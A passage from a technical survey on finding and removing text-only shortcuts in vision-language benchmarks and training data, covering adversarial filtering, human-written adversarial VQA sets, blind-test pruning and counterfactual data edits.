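2. Split the items at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label from the features, and record its predictions for the held-out items.
3. Repeat this with many random splits.
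4. Give each item a predictability score: the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the k items with the highest scores, provided that their scores reach a threshold τ.
6. Start again with what is left. Stop when fewer than k items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

The invented round below has six yes/no questions. Each of ten random splits uses three questions for training and holds out the other three, and the splits are arranged so that every question gets five predictions. The threshold is 0.75, and k is 2.

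| Question | Answer | Correct predictions | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clock on the wall? | yes | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | removed |
| Is there a clock on the tower? | yes | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | removed |
| Is the man standing? | no | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | kept |
| Is the woman standing? | no | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | kept |
| Is the man wearing a hat? | yes | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | kept |
| Is there a clock by the bed? | no | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | kept |

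The classifiers had learned that "clock" goes with "yes". Removing the first two questions removes that pattern from the data, so AFLite has to score the remaining questions again in the next round. In a larger set with 90 "yes" and 10 "no" questions about clocks, repeated rounds would mostly remove "yes" questions until the word stopped predicting the answer. AFLite can therefore rebalance a dataset without anyone having to notice that "clock" predicts "yes".

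However, AFLite doesn't distinguish questions that can be answered through a shortcut from questions that are just easy. If the features describe the image as well as the text, AFLite will also discard questions that the classifier answers by recognising what is in the picture.

Le Bras and colleagues first tried AFLite on artificial data with known false clues. The task was to tell apart points in different concentric rings, which a linear classifier can't do. When they added a false clue to 75% of the points, the linear classifier could solve the task. AFLite removed most of the points with the false clue. The linear classifier then failed again, while a more flexible one that could learn the rings still succeeded.

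For real data, they used SNLI, the dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on filtered data may do worse just because it has fewer examples, so they added a random-removal control, a training set of the same size chosen at random. The table gives results for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

| Training data | Both sentences | Second sentence only | People |
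|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 examples | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| 92,000 chosen at random | 88.3% | 70.4% | 88.1% |
| 92,000 left by AFLite | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

Removing five sixths of the data at random lowered the model's score by only 4.3 points, so the size of the training set explains little of the 30-point fall. The control doesn't show whether filtering made the model better or worse at the task, because the last row also uses a filtered test set. People also score 10.3 points lower on that test set. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may have removed some examples that were simply easy. A model given only the second sentence still scores 48.5%, well above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so some of the shortcut remained.

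Tests from other sources better show whether filtered training data help. One is HANS, which catches models that assume one sentence follows from another because they share words. The filtered and random training sets had 182,000 examples each. On one part of HANS, RoBERTa scored 94.1% after training on the filtered set, 56.6% after the random set and 88.4% after the full data. The filtered set also beat the full data on the other two parts, by 17 or 18 points. But in a different test, the random set did best on examples that require knowledge of the world.

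The benefit for images was smaller. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that are unusually hard to classify. An image classifier trained on the 40% of ImageNet left by AFLite scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A, compared with 8.5% for one trained on a random 40% and 20.6% for one trained on all of ImageNet. Filtering worked better than random selection, but the gain was smaller than the loss from discarding 60% of the photographs.

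These experiments cover text and images separately. Iterative Bias Pruning, a later method, adapts AFLite to benchmarks that combine them.

### Captions that a text model can reject

Filtering can also repair tests in which a model picks an image's true caption over an altered one. These tests are meant to show whether a model understands how the things in a picture relate to each other. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined several whose creators had altered the captions by rule, for example by swapping words. Such a swap can turn "The horse is eating the grass" into "The grass is eating the horse", which anyone can reject without the picture.

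Hsieh's group ran two text-only models on these tests, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that rates its grammar. Such models outscored the leading vision-and-language models of the time.

For their own test, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write false captions that were fluent and sensible. They then filtered the pairs using the same two text models. For each pair, they calculated

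margin = score of the true caption − score of the false caption.

A positive margin means the text alone favours the true caption. The filter keeps equal numbers of pairs with positive and negative margins of similar size. If 70 pairs had a margin of about +0.2 and 30 had about −0.2, it would keep 30 of each. A program that always picks the more plausible caption would then be right half the time.

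Training methods that had produced large gains on the older tests helped much less on SugarCrepe. Some of the earlier gains probably came from learning to recognise odd sentences.

SugarCrepe's filter balances only what its two text models measure, so other clues in the wording could remain. Winoground's paired images rule out all such clues, but each item needs a second suitable photograph, which SugarCrepe does not require.

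### Questions written to fool a model

In 2021, two groups working separately had people look directly for a model's mistakes. They gave their datasets nearly the same name and released them on the same website.

Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, built AdVQA from COCO photographs. A worker saw a photograph and typed questions about it. MoViE+MCAN, the model that won the 2020 VQA Challenge, answered each one immediately. The worker continued until the model got one wrong or had answered at least ten. Other workers checked that the model's answer was wrong and that the question needed the image, and ten more people supplied answers.

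Workers asked 208,932 questions, and the checks confirmed that the model had failed on 36% of them. Finding a confirmed failure took about five tries and under four minutes on average. The final dataset has 46,807 questions.

| System | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| MoViE+MCAN, the copy that workers attacked | 73.6% | 13.9% |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained again | 69.8% | 30.0% |
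| UNITER-Large | 73.6% | 29.7% |
| VisualBERT | 70.4% | 32.0% |
| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.7% | 36.6% |
| BERT, question only | 43.6% | 30.2% |

The 13.9% score doesn't measure the attacked model's general ability, because workers chose questions that the model got wrong. The score is above zero mainly because people disagreed about some answers. On a sample of questions where all ten people agreed, the model scored below 0.2%.

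The other models also did badly, and most were no better than BERT without the image. This is partly because AdVQA requires different skills from VQA v2. Questions with numerical answers make up 36% of AdVQA, compared with 12% of VQA v2, and M4C's lead suggests that reading text in images matters too.

AdVQA also has a language prior. "No" is the right answer to about 66% of its yes/no questions. BERT scored 67% on these, while the retrained MoViE+MCAN scored 50%. Workers had no reason to keep the answers balanced, and a question whose answer is "no" works well against a model that tends to say "yes". When Sheng and colleagues trained VisualBERT further on 10,000 AdVQA questions, its score rose from 32.0% to 39.5%. Some of that gain may come from learning which answers are common in AdVQA.

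Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial VQA*, tried to keep their questions from depending on one model's weaknesses. For each question, a program randomly picked LXMERT, UNITER-Base or UNITER-Large to answer it. Data collection ran for three rounds. After each round, they retrained the models on the new questions, and workers then tried to fool the retrained versions. The images came from the web, social media posts and the films in VCR, so the models had not seen them when training on VQA v2.

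Workers needed only 1.6 tries per image on average, and the number did not rise as the models got more training. Counting questions grew from 23% of a sample in the first round to 35% in the third. Automatic attacks were much less efficient. One program that replaces words with synonyms fooled a model 1.4% of the time and needed about 40 tries.

| Model | Did workers attack it? | VQA v2 | Adversarial VQA, ordinary training | Adversarial VQA, after training on all three rounds |
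|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | No | 67.6% | 19.7% | 22.8% |
| ClipBERT | No | 69.1% | 21.2% | 24.4% |
| LXMERT | Yes | 72.3% | 19.3% | 24.1% |
| UNITER-Base | Yes | 72.7% | 18.8% | 24.1% |
| UNITER-Large | Yes | 73.8% | 20.6% | 24.8% |

Training on about 142,000 of these questions raised scores by only 3 to 6 points. After training on the adversarial questions alone, UNITER-Base scored 24.8% on the third round with images and 22.9% without. Both scores are low, so the model was failing to use the image on questions that needed it. On an ordinary benchmark, such a small gap would instead suggest that the text gives the answers away.

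Li and colleagues also tried the random-image regulariser, which had done well on VQA-CP by exploiting the reversed answers. In their experiments, it raised UpDn's score on VQA-CP from 40.6% to 44.0% but left its score on Adversarial VQA unchanged at about 24%. It did not help there because people who write questions to fool a model do not reverse its training answers in any regular way.

All these scores are from 2021, when models were much weaker than they are now. Those models scored close to humans on VQA v2, and the scores here show how far that benchmark overstated their abilities.

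### Whether the adversary distorts the results

An adversarial test can be unfair to the model used to build it. Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made of the 20 questions A missed, A would score 0% and B about 80%, although the two are equally accurate on the full set.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue more broadly that adversarial selection guarantees low scores for current models but obscures the abilities that a benchmark should measure. If the adversary already has a skill, the filter removes the questions that test it, so a model that lacks the skill loses no points.

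In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues used AFLite to filter language test sets with 18 different adversary models. Stronger adversaries produced harder tests, but the choice of adversary could change how models ranked. AFLite also kept a disproportionate number of examples whose labels people disagreed about, so comparisons between models depended heavily on disputed answers.

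On AdVQA, the copy of MoViE+MCAN that workers had tried to fool scored 16 points lower than a copy of the same design retrained from a different random start. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the workers had partly adapted to that copy's quirks. They also mention a less worrying possibility, that the other models had an advantage because the researchers used AdVQA's validation questions to choose the best version of each.

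The retrained copy scored 30% on these questions, but it should have scored close to its usual 70% if its mistakes were unrelated to the attacked copy's. This suggests that most of the questions are hard for other reasons.

Picking the adversary at random seems to reduce the distortion. In the third round of Adversarial VQA, workers attacked models that had trained on the first two rounds. On the third-round test, these versions of UNITER-Base, UNITER-Large and LXMERT scored 18.7%, 17.1% and 19.6%, while versions trained without any adversarial questions scored 20.2%, 19.8% and 21.3%. The extra training had improved the models on the earlier rounds, but they did worse on the questions chosen to defeat them. The gap was only 1 to 3 points, compared with 16 in AdVQA.

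Supporters of adversarial selection reply that the questions are also hard for models that had no part in choosing them. UpDn scored about the same on Adversarial VQA as the three attacked models. ClipBERT, which processes images differently from the others, scored only a point or two higher. Le Bras and colleagues found that a filter built with a much weaker model still cut RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI by 13.7 points.

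This answers the objection that the test is hard only for the adversary, but not the objection that it misranks models, since a test can lower every model's score and still put them in the wrong order. The SNLI results allow a small check of the ranking.

| Model behind the filter | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 91.3% | 92.6% | 1.3 points |
| ESIM with GloVe, an older model | 74.7% | 78.9% | 4.2 points |
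| BERT | 61.8% | 71.4% | 9.6 points |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 62.6% | 5.6 points |

RoBERTa stays ahead in every row, even when it was the adversary. Its lead is largest when BERT was the adversary and 4 points smaller when RoBERTa was. These models are far enough apart that the choice of adversary doesn't change their order, but a 4-point shift could decide which model comes first when two are only a point or two apart.

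Adversarial filtering is less likely to misrank models when the adversary has no access to the image. SugarCrepe's filter, for instance, balances the pairs by how their captions read, and no vision-and-language model's mistakes influence which pairs it keeps. A text-only adversary can still favour some models over others, but it won't remove a question because a particular model interpreted the image correctly.

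Reporting results on an ordinary test alongside the adversarial one also helps, because the ordinary test still covers skills the adversary already had. Li and colleagues recommend this, describing their dataset as a complement to VQA v2 rather than a replacement. Sheng and colleagues also recommend it, so that models don't improve on AdVQA by getting worse on VQA v2.

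## Removing test questions that can be answered without the image

Most benchmarks for multimodal language models have only a test set, so there are no training questions to rebalance. Researchers instead look for test questions that a model can answer from the text alone, then drop or rewrite them. The result depends on which models they use for this check and how often they mistake a lucky guess for a shortcut.

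### Filtering and rewriting with language models

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduces MMStar, which combines questions from six older benchmarks. Some questions in those benchmarks can be answered without the image, such as one asking for the capital of Nebraska and another asking for the shape of "the round dirt circle". MMStar's creators gave 22,401 questions to eight text-only language models and kept the 11,607 that at most two models answered correctly. Three experts then selected 1,500 that depended on the image and covered a range of skills and difficulty levels.

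On the finished test, the best of 22 text-only models scored 26.4%, against 24.6% for random guessing. The 22 included the eight models used to filter the questions, whose low scores were partly guaranteed, but the other 14 also scored near or below chance.

MMStar's creators also wanted to detect models that had met the test questions during their training with images. They measure this as

leakage = max(0, S(blind) − S(base)),

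where S(blind) is the model's score without images and S(base) is the score of its language model before any training with images. Monkey-Chat has the highest leakage on MMStar, at 17.6 points. Yet it scored only 24.8% without images, about what guessing would give, so there is no sign that it had memorised anything. The figure is high because its language model scored just 7.2%, probably by often refusing to answer.

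Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, repaired MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions. In one MMMU question, a model has to label the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium. The text-only model Llama-3-70B remarked that it could not see the image, then correctly picked the option with the stages in their standard order. The repair had three steps:

1. Four text-only models answered each question ten times and had to choose an option even if they said they needed the image. Yue's group dropped a question if at least three of the models were right more than five times.
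2. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions and raised the number of options from four to ten, using distractors that GPT-4o wrote and people reviewed. Experts removed another 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.
3. Annotators also made a second version of each question as a photo or screenshot, so that a model has to read the question from the picture.

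Going from four answer options to ten lowered GPT-4o's score from 64.7% to 54.0% and the score for random guessing from 24.9% to 12.8%. If GPT-4o guessed at random on every question it couldn't solve, it solved about 53% of the questions with four options and 47% with ten. Nearly half of the drop in its score would then come from fewer correct guesses.

Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions instead of dropping them when they built *MicroVQA*, a benchmark of 1,042 questions about microscope images. Biologists spent 30 to 40 minutes on each question, so discarding many would have wasted hours of their work. When a language model turned their long answers into ordinary multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 93% without the images. Many of the wrong options were vague or could be ruled out with general knowledge of biology.

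After a first rewrite in the style of medical exams, a program called RefineBot revises the questions. One model answers a question and explains how it chose. A second model rewrites the question and distractors to defeat that strategy. For example, if the question asks about processes inside a virus, a distractor about its surface is easy to reject, so the second model replaces it with another internal process. A third model checks that the question still means the same thing. This repeats until the first model gets the question wrong, the third model rejects a rewrite, or the program reaches a set number of rounds. The biologist who wrote the question then corrects the result.

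RefineBot made the questions much harder for every model, including those not used in the rewriting. GPT-4o, which was used, fell from 79.7% to 46.8%, a relative drop of 41%. OpenAI's o1, which was not used, fell from 81.6% to 52.8%, a relative drop of 35%. Burgess and colleagues acknowledge a small bias against the models they used. The drop in scores doesn't show how many shortcuts RefineBot removed, because more plausible wrong options make a question harder even for someone who uses the image.

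### Why these repairs wear off

Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions correctly without the images. They apparently used the four-option version, which lacks the extra distractors. Random guessing would get about 430 right. If GPT-5.1 could answer some questions without the image and guessed the rest at random, it could answer about 530, or 31% of the test.

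The original filter was lenient, because it kept questions that two of its four models could reliably answer without the image. Newer models have also learned more facts. Asadi and colleagues argue that public benchmarks inevitably end up in training data, so each one is out of date by the time the next generation of models appears.

Rewriting the questions has not worked much better over time. Without the images, GPT-5.1 scores 43.8% on MicroVQA, about twice the 22.0% that Burgess and colleagues report for random guessing.

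### Training a model on the test set

A blind test measures what a model can already answer. Brown and colleagues designed the Test-set Stress-Test to measure what a model could learn from a test's own questions and answers. It uses cross-validation:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts.
2. Train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers in four of the parts.
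3. Score the trained model on the fifth part.
4. Start again with the original model and hold out a different part, until every part has had its turn.

Each question gets a bias score from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The average bias score, minus the same model's average before training, shows how much the model learned from the rest of the test.

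| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Some gains differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores because of rounding.)

The two benchmarks with large gains build their questions from templates, which makes patterns easy to learn. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, "books" is the correct answer in 60 of the 64 where it is an option, and "bookcase" in none of the 42 where it is. VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar have similar blind-test scores before training, 25.5 and 24.2, so they look equally safe. Training raises those scores by 13.6 and 5.4 points, so the blind test before training missed most of the difference between the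 two benchmarks.

Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from training on the rest of MMMU, yet GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies mainly on what it learned in earlier training. The stress test cannot distinguish general knowledge from memory of the MMMU questions themselves, because the model would have acquired both beforehand. The near-zero gain also depends on the measure, since the share of questions for which Qwen2-7B ranked the right option first rose by 5.4 points.

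A simpler detector can show what the pattern is. Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on features such as the average size of each type of object. On VSI-Bench questions about object size, it scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer. Dishwashers average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so a model can estimate their size closely without the image. Radiators vary much more, averaging 146 cm with a standard deviation of 110 cm. Designers could therefore drop the dishwasher questions or find objects whose sizes vary more.

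### Pruning VSI-Bench and MMMU

Iterative Bias Pruning applies AFLite's loop to the bias scores. It removes the highest-scoring questions in batches and rescores the rest after each batch. Unlike AFLite's usual classifiers, the detector takes only text as input.

Brown and colleagues also made VSI-Bench-Debiased, writing a separate filter by hand for each type of question. The filters were based on patterns in the answers, such as how close an object is to the average size for its type. They removed 2,768 of 5,130 questions, or 54%.

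They tested LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model, after training it on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but different scenes. The training had raised its score on the original test by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them, so most of the improvement did not require vision. Filtering the test lowered the trained model's score from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. The table compares the vision-blind gap after different ways of removing questions.

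| Questions removed | Questions kept | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,130 | 12.4 |
| 54% by hand-written filters | 2,362 | 16.7 |
| 54% at random, average of ten runs | about 2,360 | 12.4 |
| 54% by algorithm, same share of each question type | 2,360 | 14.1 |
| 54% by algorithm, same number of each type as the hand-written filters | 2,362 | 14.5 and 14.7 in two runs |
| 19.5% by algorithm, without balancing question types | 4,130 | 12.4 |

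The random-removal control shows that making the test smaller does not widen the gap. But the hand-written filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones. In the fourth row, the algorithm kept the mix the same and still widened the gap by 1.7 points, so the choice of questions to remove within each type must have mattered.

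The last row shows why a repair shouldn't be judged by the detector that guided it. The average bias score of the remaining questions fell steadily as the algorithm removed more of them, but after 1,000 removals the gap was the same as before.

The scores before and after filtering also imply that the model averaged about 64 on the discarded questions with the videos and 56 without them. The filters therefore discarded many questions on which the video helped, along with those the model could answer from the text.

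The gap also widened more for some models than for others. It grew by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model for spatial reasoning, and by 4.3 for the trained LLaVA-Video-7B, the two models with the highest blind scores on the original test. Removing a benchmark's patterns has little effect on models that have not learned them, and for four of the other five models the gap changed by less than a point.

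The researchers used MMMU as a negative control, expecting pruning to do little there. They removed 100 of the 900 questions, choosing those on which Qwen2-7B had gained most from training. The gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5, within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 that they got by removing questions at random 1,000 times. They call the control weak because this model's gap also hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased, even though VSI-Bench has strong shortcuts to remove.

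Pruning can also create new patterns. If a filter removes objects of typical size, for instance, a model could learn to avoid the typical answer, as on VQA-CP. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on the filtered set, but they recommend doing so before releasing a refined version.

Which questions are removed also depends on the detector. The random forest's list of 1,000 questions to remove included only 68 of the 200 on the language model's list. Even replacing Qwen2-7B with another language model, LLaMA-3-8B, changed about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions. The paper concludes that there is no single correct pruned set.

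### Removing every question that any model guesses

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark again for each new comparison of models. Their method, B-Clean, runs every model in the comparison without images and removes each question that at least one of them gets right. An optional step trains a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training set, then removes the questions that model can answer. All the models then answer the remaining questions with the images.

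B-Clean, applied without the optional step to three benchmarks and three models, removed 74% to 77% of the questions. The table gives scores with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
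| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Rankings changed on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, which the paper takes as a sign that text-based answers had inflated the original ranking. On both, Gemini 3 Pro stayed first while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. The new order is far from certain because it depends on about five questions in MMMU-Pro and ten in MedXpertQA-MM. The stronger result is that GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro.

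B-Clean would remove many questions even from a benchmark whose text gives no clue to any answer. If three models guess independently among five options, each is wrong 80% of the time. All three are then wrong on 0.8³ ≈ 51% of questions, and B-Clean removes the other 49%. The same calculation for the other filters, with four options per question, shows how much the share removed depends on the filter's rule.

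| Method | Removes a question if | Sound questions lost to random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | at least 3 of 4 models are right in more than half of ten attempts | under 0.01%, or 5% if each model always repeats its first guess |
| MMStar | at least 3 of 8 models are right | 32% |
| B-Clean | any of 3 models is right | 49% |

The models also agreed little about which questions they could answer without the image. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 got 456 questions right this way, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 468 and Gemini 3 Pro got 335. B-Clean would have kept 574 questions if these correct answers had overlapped as much as possible, and about 219 if they had been statistically independent. It actually kept 240. These totals imply that all three models were right on at most 228 of the 802 removed questions, so most removals reflect luck or clues that only one or two models used.

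B-Clean makes the test smaller and leaves questions that are unusually hard for these models, whereas losing sound questions at random would only make the test smaller. A model that cannot interpret an image, and so repeats the answer it gave without it, will score 0% on the cleaned test because B-Clean has removed every question for which that answer was right. If the model makes a new guess instead, it will score 20%.

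GPT-5.1's 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA is below that 20% and below the 22.0% that Burgess and colleagues give for random guessing on the full test. This doesn't show that the model made little use of the images. Its overall results imply that, with images, it correctly answered at least 185 (32%) of the 586 questions it had missed without them. It scored lower on the cleaned test because B-Clean also removed the questions that the other two models could answer without images, and GPT-5.1 did much better on those.

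Asadi and colleagues caution that scores after cleaning can only be used to compare the models that took part in the cleaning, and don't measure visual ability in absolute terms. Adding models to the comparison shrinks the test further. Ten models guessing at random would remove 89% of sound five-option questions. Running each blind test several times and removing only the questions a model consistently gets right, as in MMMU-Pro, would greatly reduce these losses.

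### Working out what each question needs

A text-only filter can only keep or drop a question, and it misses questions that a model can answer from the image and options alone. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead estimate which evidence each question needs. Their method, SRCoD, uses four categories: the text is enough, the image is enough, either is enough, or the model needs both.

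SRCoD combines two kinds of evidence. One is an estimate of how much information the image and text each contain about the answer. The other comes from a varied group of models that answer each question with both inputs, with one, and with neither. A statistical model adjusts for the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question, much as exam boards do when they compare students who took different papers. It then estimates the probability of a correct answer with neither input (p₀), the image only (pᵥ), the text only (pₜ) and both (pᵥₜ), and calculates four scores:

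- either is enough: min(pᵥ, pₜ) − p₀
- image is enough: pᵥ − max(pₜ, p₀)
- text is enough: pₜ − max(pᵥ, p₀)
- both are needed: pᵥₜ − max(pᵥ, pₜ)

Each question goes in the category with the highest score. The invented probabilities below illustrate this for two questions. The first, an example from the paper, asks for the capital of Wyoming and comes with a map highlighting the state.

| Question | p₀ | pᵥ | pₜ | pᵥₜ | Either | Image | Text | Both |
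|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Wyoming? | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Which labelled point is the resting potential? | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The Wyoming question falls under "either is enough", and the question about a graph of a nerve signal needs both inputs.

To check the categories, Zhang and colleagues had people label 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. SRCoD's labels matched the human labels on 61.3% of questions on average. The best earlier method, which used only the models' answers, matched on 55.8%, and labels based on simple differences in accuracy between the conditions matched on 41.5%. Random labels would match on 25%. On MMMU, SRCoD matched on only 54.8%, compared with 50.3% for the simple differences. Using these categories to delete questions automatically would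 therefore lead to many mistakes, though they could help people decide which questions to review.

The results also depend on the models that answer the questions. If all the models read molecular diagrams badly, a question that can be answered from the diagram alone may appear to require the text too. Human annotations have a similar weakness, because whether the text is enough depends on what the annotator already knows. Someone who knows the stages of a viral infection can label them without the picture, just as Llama-3-70B did.

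## Training models on repaired data

Repairing a test changes what its scores measure, but the training data must also change for a model to learn something different. VQA v2's paired photographs gave early evidence that training on repaired data can help. Later researchers edited training examples automatically, kept only the most useful ones, or built new ones that a model can't answer without using the image.

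A model trained on repaired data may score higher for reasons other than relying less on shortcuts. The repaired set is often larger, and researchers often change the training method at the same time. The test may also contain the same kinds of edits as the training data.

### Hiding the evidence for an answer

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, create training examples in which the old answer is no longer justified. If the question is about the colour of a man's tie, they hide the tie and change the answer from "green" to "not green". The method works as follows:

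1. Shortlist the objects whose names are closest in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer.
2. Measure how much each object affects the model's probability for the correct answer, and pick out the few that matter most.
3. Show the model only those objects, and note which answers it ranks highest.
4. Train the model on the rest of the image, no longer counting those answers as correct.

For other examples, the method keeps the image and masks the most influential word in the question, leaving opening words such as "What color" in place. Both kinds of example teach the model when to drop an answer without teaching it which answer to give instead.

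The edits raised the accuracy of an ordinary model, UpDn, only from 39.7% to 41.2% on VQA-CP v2. They helped the learned mixture with its entropy penalty more, raising its accuracy from 52.5% to 59.0%. Most of that gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose by 14.6 points, compared with 2.7 points on "other" questions, which are harder to answer with shortcuts. After retraining on VQA v2, the combined method scored 1.7 points lower than the learned mixture alone. It also hardly helped with VQA-CE's counterexamples.

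There is some evidence that it matters which objects the method hides. Accuracy fell gradually as Chen and colleagues let less relevant objects onto the shortlist, but they measured this on the VQA-CP test set, which they also used to compare settings. The trained model also relied more on relevant objects, but they measured relevance with the same word similarity that had produced the shortlist. Hiding objects at random would be a stronger control, especially since wrong attention maps had worked as well as correct ones in Shrestha's experiment.

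A follow-up, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), adds a loss that teaches the model to separate examples missing the decisive object or word from those that keep it.

### Edits that come with a new answer

*MUTANT* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) uses edits whose new answer a program can usually work out. Removing one of three people from a photograph changes the answer to "How many people are there?" from "three" to "two". An image generator fills the gap so that its outline doesn't reveal the edit. Inverting an object's colours changes the answer to a question about its colour.

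About 72% of the edits change the question instead. "Is the lady holding the baby?" becomes "Is the lady not holding the baby?", which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". If masking a word makes a question unanswerable, the new answer is a broad category such as "color".

The full method also changes the training. One addition teaches the model which answers suit each type of question, however common they are. Another compares the original example with its edited version and penalises

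| similarity of the two correct answers − similarity of the two predicted answers |,

so that the model's answer changes about as much as the correct one does. A third trains the model to match the image and question to the meaning of the answer.

The table separates the effect of the edited examples from that of the full method on VQA-CP v2.

| Model | Training | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall |
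|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | Original examples | 42.3% | 11.9% | 46.1% | 39.7% |
| UpDn | With edited examples | 61.5% | 35.9% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| UpDn | Full method | 88.9% | 49.7% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| LXMERT | Original examples | 42.8% | 18.9% | 55.5% | 46.2% |
| LXMERT | With edited examples | 73.2% | 32.9% | 59.3% | 59.7% |
| LXMERT | Full method | 93.2% | 67.2% | 57.8% | 69.5% |

The edited examples alone raised both models' scores on "other" questions by about 4 points. This is better evidence that the models learned to use the image than the larger overall gains are, because turning "yes" into "no" also evens out the answers to each type of question, which undoes some of the skew that VQA-CP builds into its training set. The full method added almost 10 points to LXMERT's overall score but lowered its score on "other" questions.

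The edits also made the training set about 2.5 times as large, and the main comparisons include no control with the same number of random edits. With the rest of the method unchanged, LXMERT scored 67.9% when only questions were edited and 64.9% when only images were. Editing questions seems to have helped at least as much as editing images, although there were more than twice as many edited questions.

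LXMERT doesn't seem to have learned just to reverse the usual answers. After training it on VQA-CP with the edits, Gokhale and colleagues tested it on VQA v2's official test without retraining. It scored 67.6% overall and 88.6% on yes/no questions, far more than reversal could achieve on a test where "yes" and "no" are both common. They don't report matching scores for LXMERT trained without the edits, so it is unclear how much the edits contributed.

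When Gokhale and colleagues trained on VQA v2 instead, the full method lowered UpDn's accuracy by 0.9 points and LXMERT's by 3.9. Adding the learned mixture lowered both models' accuracy on VQA-CP by about 6 points. They suggest that the mixture suppresses useful links along with harmful ones. A model should stop assuming that the sport is tennis, but it still needs to know that "What sport" calls for a sport.

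### Repairing multiple-choice options

In multiple-choice tasks, a repair also has to deal with the wrong options. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, identify two biases in the options of VCR, the dataset of questions about film stills:

- **Unbalanced matching:** The right answer tends to share more words and short phrases with the question. A program that picks the option with the most matches scores 66.3% without any training.
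- **Distractor similarity:** The wrong options resemble each other more than they resemble the right answer, which can make the right answer stand out.

A newer text model that saw only the options scored 51.8%, compared with 27.6% for the model in VCR's original test. The newer model was stronger and may also have been better at comparing the options with each other. VCR's adversarial matching therefore removed less of the shortcut than it appeared to in the original test.

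The repair, Adversarial Data Synthesis, creates new answer options and new images. It chooses distractors much as VCR did, but also checks how well they fit the objects in the picture. ChatGPT then refines them, guided by five examples that people had improved. To make the new images, a generator removes objects and fills in the background. Some images lose only irrelevant objects, so the answer stays valid, while others lose the objects that support the answer. An added loss trains the model to match the question and answer to images that still support the answer rather than to those that don't.

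Wang and colleagues tested the result on VCR's ordinary validation questions and on two new sets. VCR-Fair has about 2,700 original examples that models given only part of the input could not answer confidently, and whose options share similar amounts of text with the question. VCR-Adv has about 11,000 examples synthesized from those in VCR-Fair by the method used for the training data. The table gives results for VL-BERT, a pretrained image-and-text model.

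| Added to the training data | Ordinary VCR | VCR-Fair | VCR-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
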